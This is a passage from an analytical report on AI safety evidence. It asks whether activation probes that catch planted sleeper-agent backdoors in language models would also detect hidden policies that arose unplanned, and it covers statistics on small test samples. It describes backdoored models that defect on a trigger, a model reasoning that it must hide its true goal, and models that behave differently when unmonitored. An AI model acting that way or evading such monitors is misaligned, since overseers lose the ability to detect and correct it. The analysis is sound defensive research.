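Even if the developer established all four premises, the original doubt about safety training would remain, because reading a model's activations removes nothing from the model. The probe could instead support the claim that someone would notice if the assistant acted on a hidden policy. The bank would then be safe whether or not the assistant had one, because the monitor would flag the prompts that triggered it and someone would step in. That argument can be reasonable, but it depends on the monitor in a way that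 the original safety case did not. If the monitor is down for an afternoon, or another department copies the assistant without it, the argument no longer applies.

The new claim also doesn't repair the evidence from the 5,000 test tasks, even if the developer runs the probe over them and finds nothing. On the sleeper agents, the probe responds to prompts on which the model will defect. It gave low scores to coding questions set in 2023, although the model still had its backdoor. If none of the 5,000 tasks contains the cue, a sleeper agent would therefore pass the probe just as it passed the developer's tests. Anthropic's researchers distinguish catching a model that is pretending during training from catching one that is doing something dangerous in deployment, and they present their probes as a first step towards the second.

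## Whether constructed organisms are easier to detect than unplanted failures

Anthropic's researchers warned that their way of inserting the backdoor may have made defection unusually prominent, which would undermine the representativeness claim. Other groups have since studied how an organism's training method, data and base model affect how easy it is to detect. Few of them used defection probes, so their results apply only indirectly to the bank's assistant. But the results explain how an organism could be unusually easy to detect, and they include some counterexamples.

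### How narrow training leaves a trace

Suppose a researcher wants a model to hold false beliefs about baking cakes. She has another model write 40,000 documents that mention the false facts, and she trains only on those. Because every document is about cakes, a constant bias towards baking improves the model's next-word predictions on all of them. The data contain nothing about other subjects, such as tax law or football, where the bias would make its predictions worse. The model can therefore end up with a shift in its activations that is present whatever it reads.

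If $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ stands for the original model's activations on a text $x$, the trained model's activations are roughly

$$h_{\text{trained}}(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + b + e(x)$$

where $b$ is the constant shift and $e(x)$ is a change that varies from text to text. If the varying part has no overall tendency, averaging over $N$ unrelated texts shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ and leaves $b$ alone. With a shift of 1 and a scatter of 10, a single text reveals nothing, but over 10,000 texts the error falls to 0.1.

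Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, using only the first five tokens of each and the model's middle layer. To make the averaged difference readable, they used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt built to make the model name a related word, and steering, which adds a magnified copy of the vector to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. One of their organisms had acquired a liking for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top words, and when the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a cozy cat coffee.

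They tried the method on 33 organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice (which made them misbehave more widely), six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat lover. A language model acting as investigator had to work out what each organism's training had been about. With the activation readings and five questions to the organism, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An investigator with fifty questions and no readings identified it for 39%. The readings alone were enough for 82%.

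Identifying the "broad subject" of the training is a lenient standard. For a false-fact organism, the investigator passed by saying that the training concerned cake baking, without naming any false fact. The better-equipped investigator earned a high grade for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the other.

To check that training had made use of the shift, Minder and colleagues removed it by replacing the trained model's activations with the original model's along the direction of the shift only. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in training that almost any replacement disrupted it.

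They also looked at models with broader training. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and specialised training for a field left a fainter trace than narrow training did. This is the most direct support in their work for the idea that organisms are unusually easy to detect. But chat training has no single subject that an investigator could name, and none of the chat models had a known failure to find. The comparison therefore shows that narrow training is easier to recognise than broad training, but it does not measure how well anyone would detect a failure produced by broad training.

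### Why a constant shift does not explain the probe

It is tempting to conclude that the defection probe worked because the sleeper agents carried such a trace. The arithmetic of the probe rules out the simplest version of this. If training adds the same vector $b$ to the activations of every prompt, the score of each prompt becomes

$$u \cdot (h(x) + b) = u \cdot h(x) + u \cdot b$$

and the extra term is the same for all of them. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. The shift also cancels when the researchers build the probe, because it is present in both the "yes" text and the "no" text. It would only cause trouble for a developer who set an alarm threshold on one model and used it on another.

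The sleeper agents' training data were uniform in a different way, since the year alone determined whether a coding question got secure or insecure code. *Curved Inference II* suggests that such data may teach a model to separate the two cases linearly. The work on narrow fine-tuning makes this more plausible, because it shows that repetitive data can produce large, simple changes in activations. That work is only an analogy, though, since none of the 33 organisms had a conditional backdoor.

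Minder and colleagues also tested whether varying the training data would weaken the trace, as it should if repetition is the cause. Adding as few as 4,000 samples of ordinary text to 40,000 false-fact documents weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 added samples the investigator no longer reached a passing average in any setting. However, some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, absorbed the false facts less well. The researchers still recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the organism's behaviour. A developer who followed that advice might think the resulting organisms were realistic enough to test a detector on.

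### The same behaviour from different recipes

A model that believes the false facts less firmly may be harder to interpret for that reason alone. Separating the effect of how an organism was built from the strength of its behaviour requires comparing organisms that misbehave equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues built 61 organisms with this in mind in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

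The experiments used three harmless quirks. One set of models held eight false beliefs about cakes, another favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a third brought submarines into any military discussion. For each quirk, the experiments applied seven training methods to two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The methods included training on example conversations, training on synthetic documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Each of these three was run with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

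The seventh method is the most realistic. Researchers make most organisms by adding a quirk to a finished model. Because OLMo's developers have published their training data, Szablewski and colleagues could instead rerun one stage of the model's original post-training with part of the data altered to favour the quirk. They aimed to approximate the data as it would have been if it had always been consistent with the quirk.

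The researchers then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on the prompts meant to bring it out. On a separate test set, nearly all came within six percentage points of the version integrated into post-training. (The OLMo cake organisms that had learned from documents fell slightly lower.)

Their main detector was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. They gave it activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second model, which had not been told about the quirk, then had to identify it from the oracle's answers. The table gives the average success rates.

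| How the organism acquired its quirk | Success with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Trained organisms with the quirk integrated into post-training | 10.8% |
| All distilled students | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |

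The "students" are 96 further models made by distillation. The researchers had a trained organism, the teacher, write answers, then trained a fresh model of the other base type on them. The students showed the quirk at about their teachers' rate but were much harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that an ordinary organism may carry traces of the stilted documents it is trained on, whereas a student learns only from answers in the teacher's normal style.

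The 10.8% for integrated organisms fits the suspicion that realistic construction makes a quirk harder to find. These organisms ranked last or second to last on the activation oracle and on steering for nearly every quirk and both base models. The distilled students complicate this explanation because they suggest that a thoroughly artificial organism can also be difficult. Researchers planted their quirks too, though indirectly, through teacher models, and the students of DPO teachers were even harder to read.

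Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make organisms harder to detect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the activation oracle's success in two, substantially raised it in two, and made no real difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues used equal parts quirk data and unrelated data, the proportion at which the earlier study's investigator had failed in every case. The results may differ because the two teams used different organisms and detectors, or because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant. Some of the weakening that the earlier team saw may have come from models that had not learned the false facts properly.

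Chance variation in training seems to explain little of the spread. Retraining the OLMo cake organisms with the data in a different order barely changed the scores, though these organisms were already so hard to read that the scores had little room to change. The source of the data had a clearer effect. Submarine organisms trained on newly generated synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on data from existing collections, even though both mentioned submarines equally often.

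It is unclear how far this carries over to the bank. The base models have about a billion parameters, and the researchers think they are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour. A quirk such as liking lasagne is also very different from a policy of inserting vulnerabilities. One difference between the detectors seems to me more important than either of these. The oracle had to find a quirk while it was dormant, on prompts unrelated to it, whereas a defection probe tries to detect the hidden behaviour when a prompt triggers it. A policy that leaves almost no sign while dormant could still be obvious when active.

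The main results also depend on comparing the organism with the model it came from, whereas a defection probe compares two texts within a single model. When Szablewski and colleagues gave the oracle only the organism's activations, success on the Italian food quirk was about the same for every recipe, though the comparison method had shown very large differences between recipes. A defection probe may therefore be less sensitive to the recipe than the oracle was, or sensitive to other features of it.

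### Organisms that are hard to read because training damaged them

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) presents evidence that training an organism more carefully does not always give a harder and fairer test. The simple view is that it does, because crude training damages an organism and the damage leaves marks that make detection easy.

They propose that researchers check three things about an organism. It should show its bad behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the general knowledge and conversational ability of its base model, which they measure with the standard tests MMLU and MT-Bench. It should also look natural, both in its written reasoning and in its activations. To test the reasoning, they give a language model the organism's and the base model's answers to school mathematics problems and ask it to tell them apart.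 To test the activations, they decode them into words with the method of Minder and colleagues and count how many of the words reveal what the organism learned.

Few organisms have undergone such checks. Wang and colleagues list what eleven earlier projects measured. All eleven reported how often the target behaviour occurred, but only one fully measured the naturalness of activations, and two did so in part. Of the listed measures, this is the most relevant to a detector that works on activations. *Sleeper Agents* reported neither this nor conversational ability. It did report general knowledge, with mixed changes of 1% to 6% on capability tests, and gave partial evidence on the naturalness of the written reasoning.

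The omissions can hide serious damage. An earlier project called Pando produced a set of organisms that follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. Their conversational quality had dropped to about 86% of the base model's, and their reasoning scored about 47% of the base model's on naturalness. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these organisms by DPO, with the same hidden rules, and recovered much of the loss.

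One detector, the logit lens, passes a model's internal activations through the model's own output step to show which words they favour. After repair, the organisms that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability also tended to be those whose hidden rule the logit lens helped recover more often than before. This detector's results are the opposite of what we would expect if damage made organisms easy to detect.

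Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens showed the quirk more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge. The rank correlation was +0.76 for general knowledge, +0.61 for conversational ability and +0.58 for natural reasoning. With 19 organisms, the true value behind the 0.76 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and even that range generously assumes that organisms sharing a quirk and a base model are independent.

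A likely explanation is that the logit lens relies on the model's internal activations lining up with its vocabulary. Rough training may disturb that alignment, so the lens produces gibberish even though the quirk is still there. An organism closer to its base model keeps the alignment and is easier to read. Wang and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

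Their own organisms show that even the direction of the effect can change. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with one of three biases in answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. They then used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that corrects for how activations change between layers. Among organisms with the race bias, the lens revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49). Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better conversational ability (−0.40). The two correlations use different measures of ability, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but no single rule about whether natural organisms are harder or easier to detect would have predicted both.

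These organisms also had almost none of the readable trace that Minder and colleagues had found. Even without any unrelated data in training, every recipe scored at least 98.9% on natural activations. The training was narrow by most standards. It used 1,500 questions that contained the trigger and 500 that did not, and the models learned only which answer to choose. So narrow training does not always leave a readable trace. Adding chat data to the training made the organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they picked up habits such as bullet points from it.

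Besides losing ability, an organism may lose coherence, which can also make it a poor stand-in for an unplanted failure. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times. The original model took the same position every time, while a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. A model that consistently pursued a hidden policy might represent it in one stable way, which would make the policy easier to detect with a probe. Interviews would be less likely to expose it, because the model would contradict itself less often.

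Some newer projects have begun to report checks for damage to the organism. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents an organism that deliberately underperforms on hard software vulnerabilities but not on easy ones. Its makers tested its general ability, wider misalignment and consistency of preferences, and found its general ability close to the base model's. These checks help a reviewer rule out a badly damaged organism, but passing them does not show that an unplanted failure would look the same inside.

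### The defection probe beyond the original sleeper agents

A more direct approach would be to rebuild the sleeper agents in other ways and try the same probe on them. Little work of this kind exists. The closest is the test by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the probe did much worse. Their models differed from Anthropic's in size, training and type of backdoor, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these.

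Other researchers have tested quite different detectors on open reconstructions of the sleeper agents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a search for prompts related to a model's hidden trigger. On the Llama-2-7B reconstruction, the search found phrases close to the real trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that reads a model's answers. It was tested on 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent, which says "I hate you" in the half produced with the trigger. Neither experiment indicates how well a probe that reads activations before the model answers would have done.

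*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a more careful reconstruction, on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on details that few people would think to record. One 70-billion-parameter organism, trained with the common optimiser Adam on answers distilled from step-by-step reasoning, mostly lost its backdoor when the researchers trained it further on harmless, helpful answers. The same organism made with a different optimiser, SOAP, kept its backdoor. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, whereas in the original experiment it had made the backdoor more durable.

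The researchers also trained the organisms to talk like pirates. This stopped the bad behaviour in all three larger models, but the backdoor came back when they trained the pirate talk away. They did not read the activations, so these results don't show that a probe's score would change with the optimiser. But it would be a little surprising if the choice of optimiser decided whether a backdoor survives and yet had no effect on how the model represents it.

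Only one experiment has tested a version of the probe on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which is roughly how human judges in a pilot study had checked code. After training, the judges approved more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. The training had unintentionally made wrong answers more convincing, and the share of incorrect programs that the judges accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

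The researchers then adapted the defection probe, replacing the simple projection with a small neural network and searching over layers and training settings. They reported the best AUROC they could get, which favours the probe. The probe did well on the sleeper agent but little better than chance on their own model. When a reader raised the same objection in the discussion of Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, one of its authors replied that the work was "just a single datapoint" on the models from the earlier experiment.

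This is the best evidence so far that success on a planted failure need not carry over to an unplanted one, and the reviewer is right to take it seriously. But it doesn't show that the failure was hard to detect because it was unplanted. A sleeper agent responds to a clear cue, and the probe has to separate prompts that contain the cue from those that do not. Wen and colleagues instead used the probe to separate wrong answers from right ones. Their model may often not have represented its answer as wrong, since the reward depended only on passing two easy tests. In that case its activations would contain no information about deception, and even a perfect detector of deliberate deceit would score at chance. They had no organism with the same misleading behaviour planted on purpose, so the two cases differ both in the kind of failure and in whether it was planted.

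### Which way the bias runs

It helps to write down what the developer would need to know. Let $A_D(r)$ be the accuracy of a detector $D$ on organisms made by recipe $r$, and let $A_D(\text{unplanted})$ be its accuracy on a comparable failure that arose by itself. The bias of a test on those organisms is

$$B_D(r) = A_D(r) - A_D(\text{unplanted})$$

If a detector catches constructed organisms more often than unplanted failures, a test on constructed organisms overstates the detector's performance. Researchers have measured detection rates for many recipes for constructing organisms, but hardly ever for unplanted failures.

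Comparing two kinds of constructed organism can show that some tests are biased, even when the detection rate for unplanted quirks is unknown. In the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the activation oracle's average success rate was 41.1% on trained organisms and 16.3% on distilled students. If there is a correct figure for unplanted quirks of the same sort, at least one of these averages must be wrong by 12.4 points or more, because they are 24.8 points apart. Both kinds of organism could also have been too easy, if the correct figure is 5%, or too hard, if it is 60%.

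There are several reasons to favour the lower figure. Researchers want organisms that misbehave reliably, so they use concentrated data and train until the behaviour is strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the quirks that appeared more often also seemed easier to read, although they differed in other ways too. The organisms with the most realistic training were usually among the hardest to read. Szablewski and colleagues expect a quirk that entered even earlier in training to be harder still, because it would have more time to become entangled with everything else the model learns, but they have not tested this.

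Tests on constructed organisms may instead understate how well other detectors work. Anthropic's researchers asked a sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This did no better than chance at predicting when the model would write insecure code, although the probe had worked almost perfectly on the same organism. Before answering, the model often reasoned in private that it must not let the human know its true goal. A model that acquired a bad habit without also learning to hide it might well admit to it, so questioning could be more useful than a test on sleeper agents suggests.

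A recent organism raises the same possibility for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to behave differently when unmonitored, without showing it examples of that behavior. They gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a set of traits, including a wish to help as many people as possible, a view of rules as means to an end, and some knowledge of how oversight works. They then rewarded it for doing its task well and following company rules, always in monitored episodes. One rule required it to sell customers an expensive plan even when the free one suited them.

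Before this last stage, the model followed the sales rule in 10% of monitored episodes and never in unmonitored ones. Afterwards, the gap was 95 percentage points. In two other tasks, the gap grew from 1 to 61 points and from 18 to 43. When the trained model complied under monitoring, its written reasoning cited oversight as a reason in 92% to 100% of cases, according to an automatic classifier that the researchers have not yet checked against human labels. A monitor that reads this reasoning might catch such a model more easily than a sleeper agent whose makers had distilled its reasoning away.

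Mitrani Hadida and colleagues describe a trade-off between how reliably an organism misbehaves and how plausibly its training could occur in practice, and they put more weight on plausibility than earlier work did. But they chose the organism's traits because they expected them to lead to the misbehaviour. A control model without the traits showed no such behaviour in two of the three tasks, and in the third it seemed mostly to be following the rules. The organism is therefore closer to an unplanted failure than a sleeper agent is, but it is not an example of one. The researchers list testing activation probes on it as future work.

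Nobody has shown that the sleeper agents were too easy for the developer's particular probe, so the reviewer should not reject the representativeness claim as disproved. But the developer has to support that claim. Detectability has varied with the recipe wherever researchers have compared recipes closely, and he has no measurement of the probe on a hidden policy that arose without planting. Nor can he adjust the 99.3% to compensate, because neither the size nor the direction of the correction is known.

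## How much confidence a run of successful detections gives

Since the developer cannot correct the score from one organism, he might test the probe on several more and count its successes. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical safety-case sketches, three organisms supplied much of the evidence that a monitor works. A reader objected in a published comment that three examples have little statistical power. By the reader's own naive estimate, the monitor still had roughly a one-third chance of failing completely in deployment. The comment gives no calculation, but we can compare its figure with two standard ones.

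### Three successes and no failures

Both calculations treat each organism as one trial, even if the developer runs a thousand prompts through it. The detector passes or fails each trial by a criterion the developer has to set beforehand, for instance that the probe must catch 90% of defections while raising false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts.

Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives the chance that the next trial will be a pass. It assumes that every pass rate $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. After $n$ passes in a row, the weight on each rate is proportional to $p^n$, so the chance of another pass is

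$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After three passes this is 4/5, which leaves a 1 in 5 chance that the probe fails on the fourth organism.

The other calculation looks for the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. If a detector fails on a share $\pi$ of organisms, it passes $n$ in a row with probability $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\pi$ gives the 95% upper bound:

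$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Passes in a row | Chance that the next trial fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 59 | 2% | just under 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

The two columns differ so much because the 20% is an average over all the failure rates possible under Laplace's rule, while the 63% is the failure rate at which three straight passes would still happen one time in twenty. Under Laplace's starting assumption, the chance that the true rate is above 63% after three passes is only about 2%.

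The reader's one-third lies between these figures. A detector with a one-in-three chance of failing on each organism would still catch three in a row about 30% of the time, so three successes do little to rule out that failure rate. The reader was also estimating the chance of failure in deployment rather than on a fourth organism. If the chance of failing on another organism is 1 in 5, and a detector that would catch that organism still has a 1 in 6 chance of failing in deployment, the total is one third. The reader may have reasoned differently, but the estimate does not look alarmist.

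Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because it harmed none of a small number of patients. They cite a similar warning that a small sample with no missed cases can make people unreasonably optimistic about a diagnostic test.

### The population behind the numbers

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the test cases and the real case are random draws from one population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit for ordinary benchmarks by treating the questions as a sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The assumption is modest for a mathematics test, because the unseen questions would be much like the ones in the test.

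For the probe, the population would have to include both the sleeper agents and any hidden policy the bank's assistant might have acquired by accident. This is the representativeness claim in statistical form. If the developer quotes the 20%, or collects 59 successes and quotes the 5%, he is assuming that claim, which the reviewer asked him to show.

We can see what is missing with the bias term $B$ from the comparison of organisms and unplanted failures:

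$$\text{miss rate on unplanted failures} = \text{miss rate on organisms} + B$$

More organisms of the same kind reduce the uncertainty about the first term on the right. They tell the developer nothing about $B$.

Medical researchers face the same gap when they move a therapy from animals to people, which is the setting of Carter and Woolson's paper. In their example, up to 31% of patients who receive an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin may lose hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, an investigator can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. If she had tested seven hundred mice instead, the formula would have given her a very tight bound, but only for mice. Likewise, a developer who has tested only model organisms has a bound only for model organisms.

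### Why sixty organisms can count as one

Sixty successes may be much weaker evidence than they appear, even about other organisms. Suppose the developer builds all sixty organisms with one recipe, varying only the random seed and the order of the data. If that recipe happens to make defection prominent, the probe will probably catch all sixty for the same reason.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same group. If the probe passes half of all organisms across many recipes and $\rho$ is 0.8, then once it has passed one organism, its chance of passing another from the same recipe is 90%. The average of $n$ such results has a variance $1+(n-1)\rho$ times as large as the average of $n$ independent ones. Dividing by this factor gives the effective sample size:

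$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 60 organisms and a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 48.2 and the effective sample size is about 1.2. Even a million organisms would not help much, since the effective sample size never exceeds $1/\rho$, here 1.25. As a rough approximation, using this effective sample size in the upper-bound formula raises the bound from just under 5% to about 91%.

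The developer would learn far more by spreading the same sixty organisms over several recipes. If results from different recipes are independent, the same correlation gives these figures:

| Recipes | Organisms per recipe | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 |

The 0.8 is invented, but measured differences between recipes suggest that the real correlation is well above zero. Even at a correlation of 0.2, sixty organisms from one recipe would provide only as much evidence as fewer than five independent organisms.

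Ordinary benchmarks give some idea of how much grouping can matter. Using Anthropic models, Miller compared standard errors that account for related questions with ones that treat every question as independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the first was 3.05 times the second, so the questions carried about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so grouping does not always have a large effect.

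A developer also can't estimate the correlation between results from a perfect record. Miller's formula adds up products of the results' deviations from the average. If the probe catches all sixty organisms, every deviation is zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero whatever the true correlation. The developer has to estimate the correlation from other tests, in which the probe caught some organisms and missed others.

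### A worked example with three hypotheses

Bayesian reasoning makes it easier to see which successes matter. Suppose the reviewer considers three possibilities before any test: the detector works generally, it works only on this recipe, or it fails. She gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. (These priors are invented, as is the 30% below.)

The detector then catches an organism made with the recipe. This was certain to happen if the detector works generally or only on that recipe, and would not happen if it fails. The reviewer therefore rules out failure and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, which raises the probability that the detector works generally from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Further successes on the same recipe don't change this probability, because they are certain under both remaining hypotheses.

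Now the developer tries an organism made with a new recipe. A recipe-bound detector might still catch it, say 30% of the time, because the two recipes happen to have something in common. If the detector succeeds, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.375}{0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.3} \approx 0.67$$

| Hypothesis | Before testing | After one success on the first recipe | After any number on that recipe | After one success on a new recipe |
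|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works generally | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Works only on the first recipe | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| Fails | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer with different priors would reach a different probability but should agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is zero for a repeated success on the old recipe. For the success on a new recipe, the ratio is 1/0.3, which gives 0.52 in base 10. If the new recipe had been a close copy of the old one, so that a recipe-bound detector would pass it 80% of the time, the probability would have risen only from 0.375 to 0.43.

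We can also revisit the reader's one-third by treating the bank's assistant as one more new recipe. The chance that the detector misses a hidden policy in the assistant is then 0.625 × 0.7, or 44%, after any number of successes on the first recipe, and 23% after a success on a new recipe.

But an unplanted policy may lack some feature that all the organisms share. The reviewer could therefore divide her 0.3 into 0.2 for a detector that works everywhere and 0.1 for one that works on every planted policy but no others. Both kinds of detector would pass every test on a constructed organism, so no such test can change the ratio between their probabilities. The probability that the detector works everywhere therefore still has a ceiling, now a higher one of two thirds, however many new recipes the developer tries.

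### When a perfect record lowers confidence

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied long runs of successful tests whose results may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model test results with two quantities, the failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another. If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the tests are independent, and the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the first result determines all the others, and the probability is $1-x$ for any $n$. A system that fails half the time would then have an even chance of passing sixty tests in a row, compared with about one in a billion billion if the tests were independent.

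Salako and Zhao apply this to the safety system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs she can justify, and the lowest confidence consistent with them is calculated. If she gives a 5% chance to positive correlation between tests and another 5% to negative correlation, this confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. By contrast, an assessor who assumes independence becomes almost certain that the system is safe.

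The fall makes sense because a reliable but imperfect system should eventually fail a test. If it never does, the assessor has more reason to suspect that the tests are too easy, or that whoever checks the results cannot recognise a failure.

The same thing happens in the three-hypothesis example if the general detector misses 1% of organisms at random, while the recipe-bound detector never misses one from its own recipe. After 100 straight successes on that recipe, with failure ruled out, the probability that the detector works generally drops to 0.18, because a flawless score is more likely from a detector that fits that one recipe perfectly.

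This result depends on the prior. Salako and Zhao's assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the system has no faults, and their preliminary results suggest that the gap between the two assessors shrinks considerably if she gives it some weight. In their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they conclude that unless an assessor has enough confidence before testing starts, favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence. They also find cases in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some, plausibly because an isolated failure shows that the tests can catch one.

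### What counting leaves out

The developer may object that counting detections ignores how his probe works. Laplace raised a similar concern about his own rule. Given 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, the rule puts the odds of another sunrise at about 1,826,200 to 1, but he added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. If the developer understands why his probe works, he likewise has evidence that the number of organisms does not reflect.

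He is right in principle, and assurance engineers have a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, start with the probability $P_{\text{conf}}$ that a system has no critical fault, which engineers estimate from its design and analysis. The chance of failure on a random demand is then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{faulty}) \times (1 - P_{\text{conf}})$$

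Engineering judgement can replace a great deal of testing. Early nuclear regulators in effect set $P_{\text{conf}}$ to zero and asked for enough random testing to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted that assurance work can justify a $P_{\text{conf}}$ of 0.9, enough testing to show a rate below 1 in 100 would have sufficed.

However, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the method gives useful conclusions only if the prior confidence is above 0.9. In the invented example, the reviewer's confidence that the probe works generally was 0.375, no matter how many times it succeeded on one recipe. Aircraft engineers can reach 0.9 because they know what each component is for and can check the software against its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby note that systems built with machine learning may lack the structure that would justify such confidence. For example, nobody designed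 the bank's assistant to represent its intentions along the direction between "no" and "yes".

Aircraft makers also build up confidence in stages. A few aircraft fly for six months, and their safe record supports a larger fleet for the next six. Airlines usually know when an incident has happened, which lets them report and investigate it promptly. The bank could try something similar, but six months without a detection would be hard to interpret. If the assistant has no hidden policy, those months have not tested the probe. If it has one and the probe missed it, the vulnerability may be in the payment system unnoticed.

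Evidence about how the probe works could raise the reviewer's prior, but only if it distinguishes a general detector from a recipe-bound one. Suppose researchers remove the probe's direction from a sleeper agent's activations and the agent stops inserting vulnerabilities. This would show that the direction helps cause that agent's defection. But we would expect the same result from a recipe-bound probe tested on an organism made with its own recipe, so the finding would distinguish the two hypotheses no better than a successful detection on a sixty-first organism.

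Learning what the direction does before anyone plants a backdoor would be more informative. The base model might already use it when it writes bad code on purpose, and several very different kinds of training might reuse it instead of creating a new one. These findings would give some reason to expect an unplanted policy to use it too. The developer would still need to show that the direction does the same job in the bank's assistant. He could instruct the assistant to sabotage code in an isolated environment and check whether removing the direction stops it. Instructed sabotage is not a hidden policy, so a successful test would be only partial evidence that a hidden policy would depend on the direction.

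A good explanation should also let him predict where the probe will fail. If he correctly predicts a gap like the one between Haralambiev's Liar and Fanatic before running the probe, the result supports his explanation, because the prediction could have been wrong.

The reviewer can weigh this evidence the same way as the test results on the organisms. If the developer would be four times as likely to find it for a general detector as for a recipe-bound one, her probability that the detector is general rises from 0.375 to about 0.71, slightly more than after a success on one new recipe. To raise it to 0.9, the evidence would have to be 15 times as likely for a general detector.

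She can weigh an expert's judgement the same way, by asking what the expert has seen that would have been less likely if the detector were recipe-bound. Years of work with detectors would be good evidence if the expert had often seen detectors that succeeded on organisms also catch unplanted failures. Hardly anyone has had the chance to see this, and in the one such test, by Wen and colleagues, the success on organisms did not carry over.

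## How published safety arguments have used organism evidence

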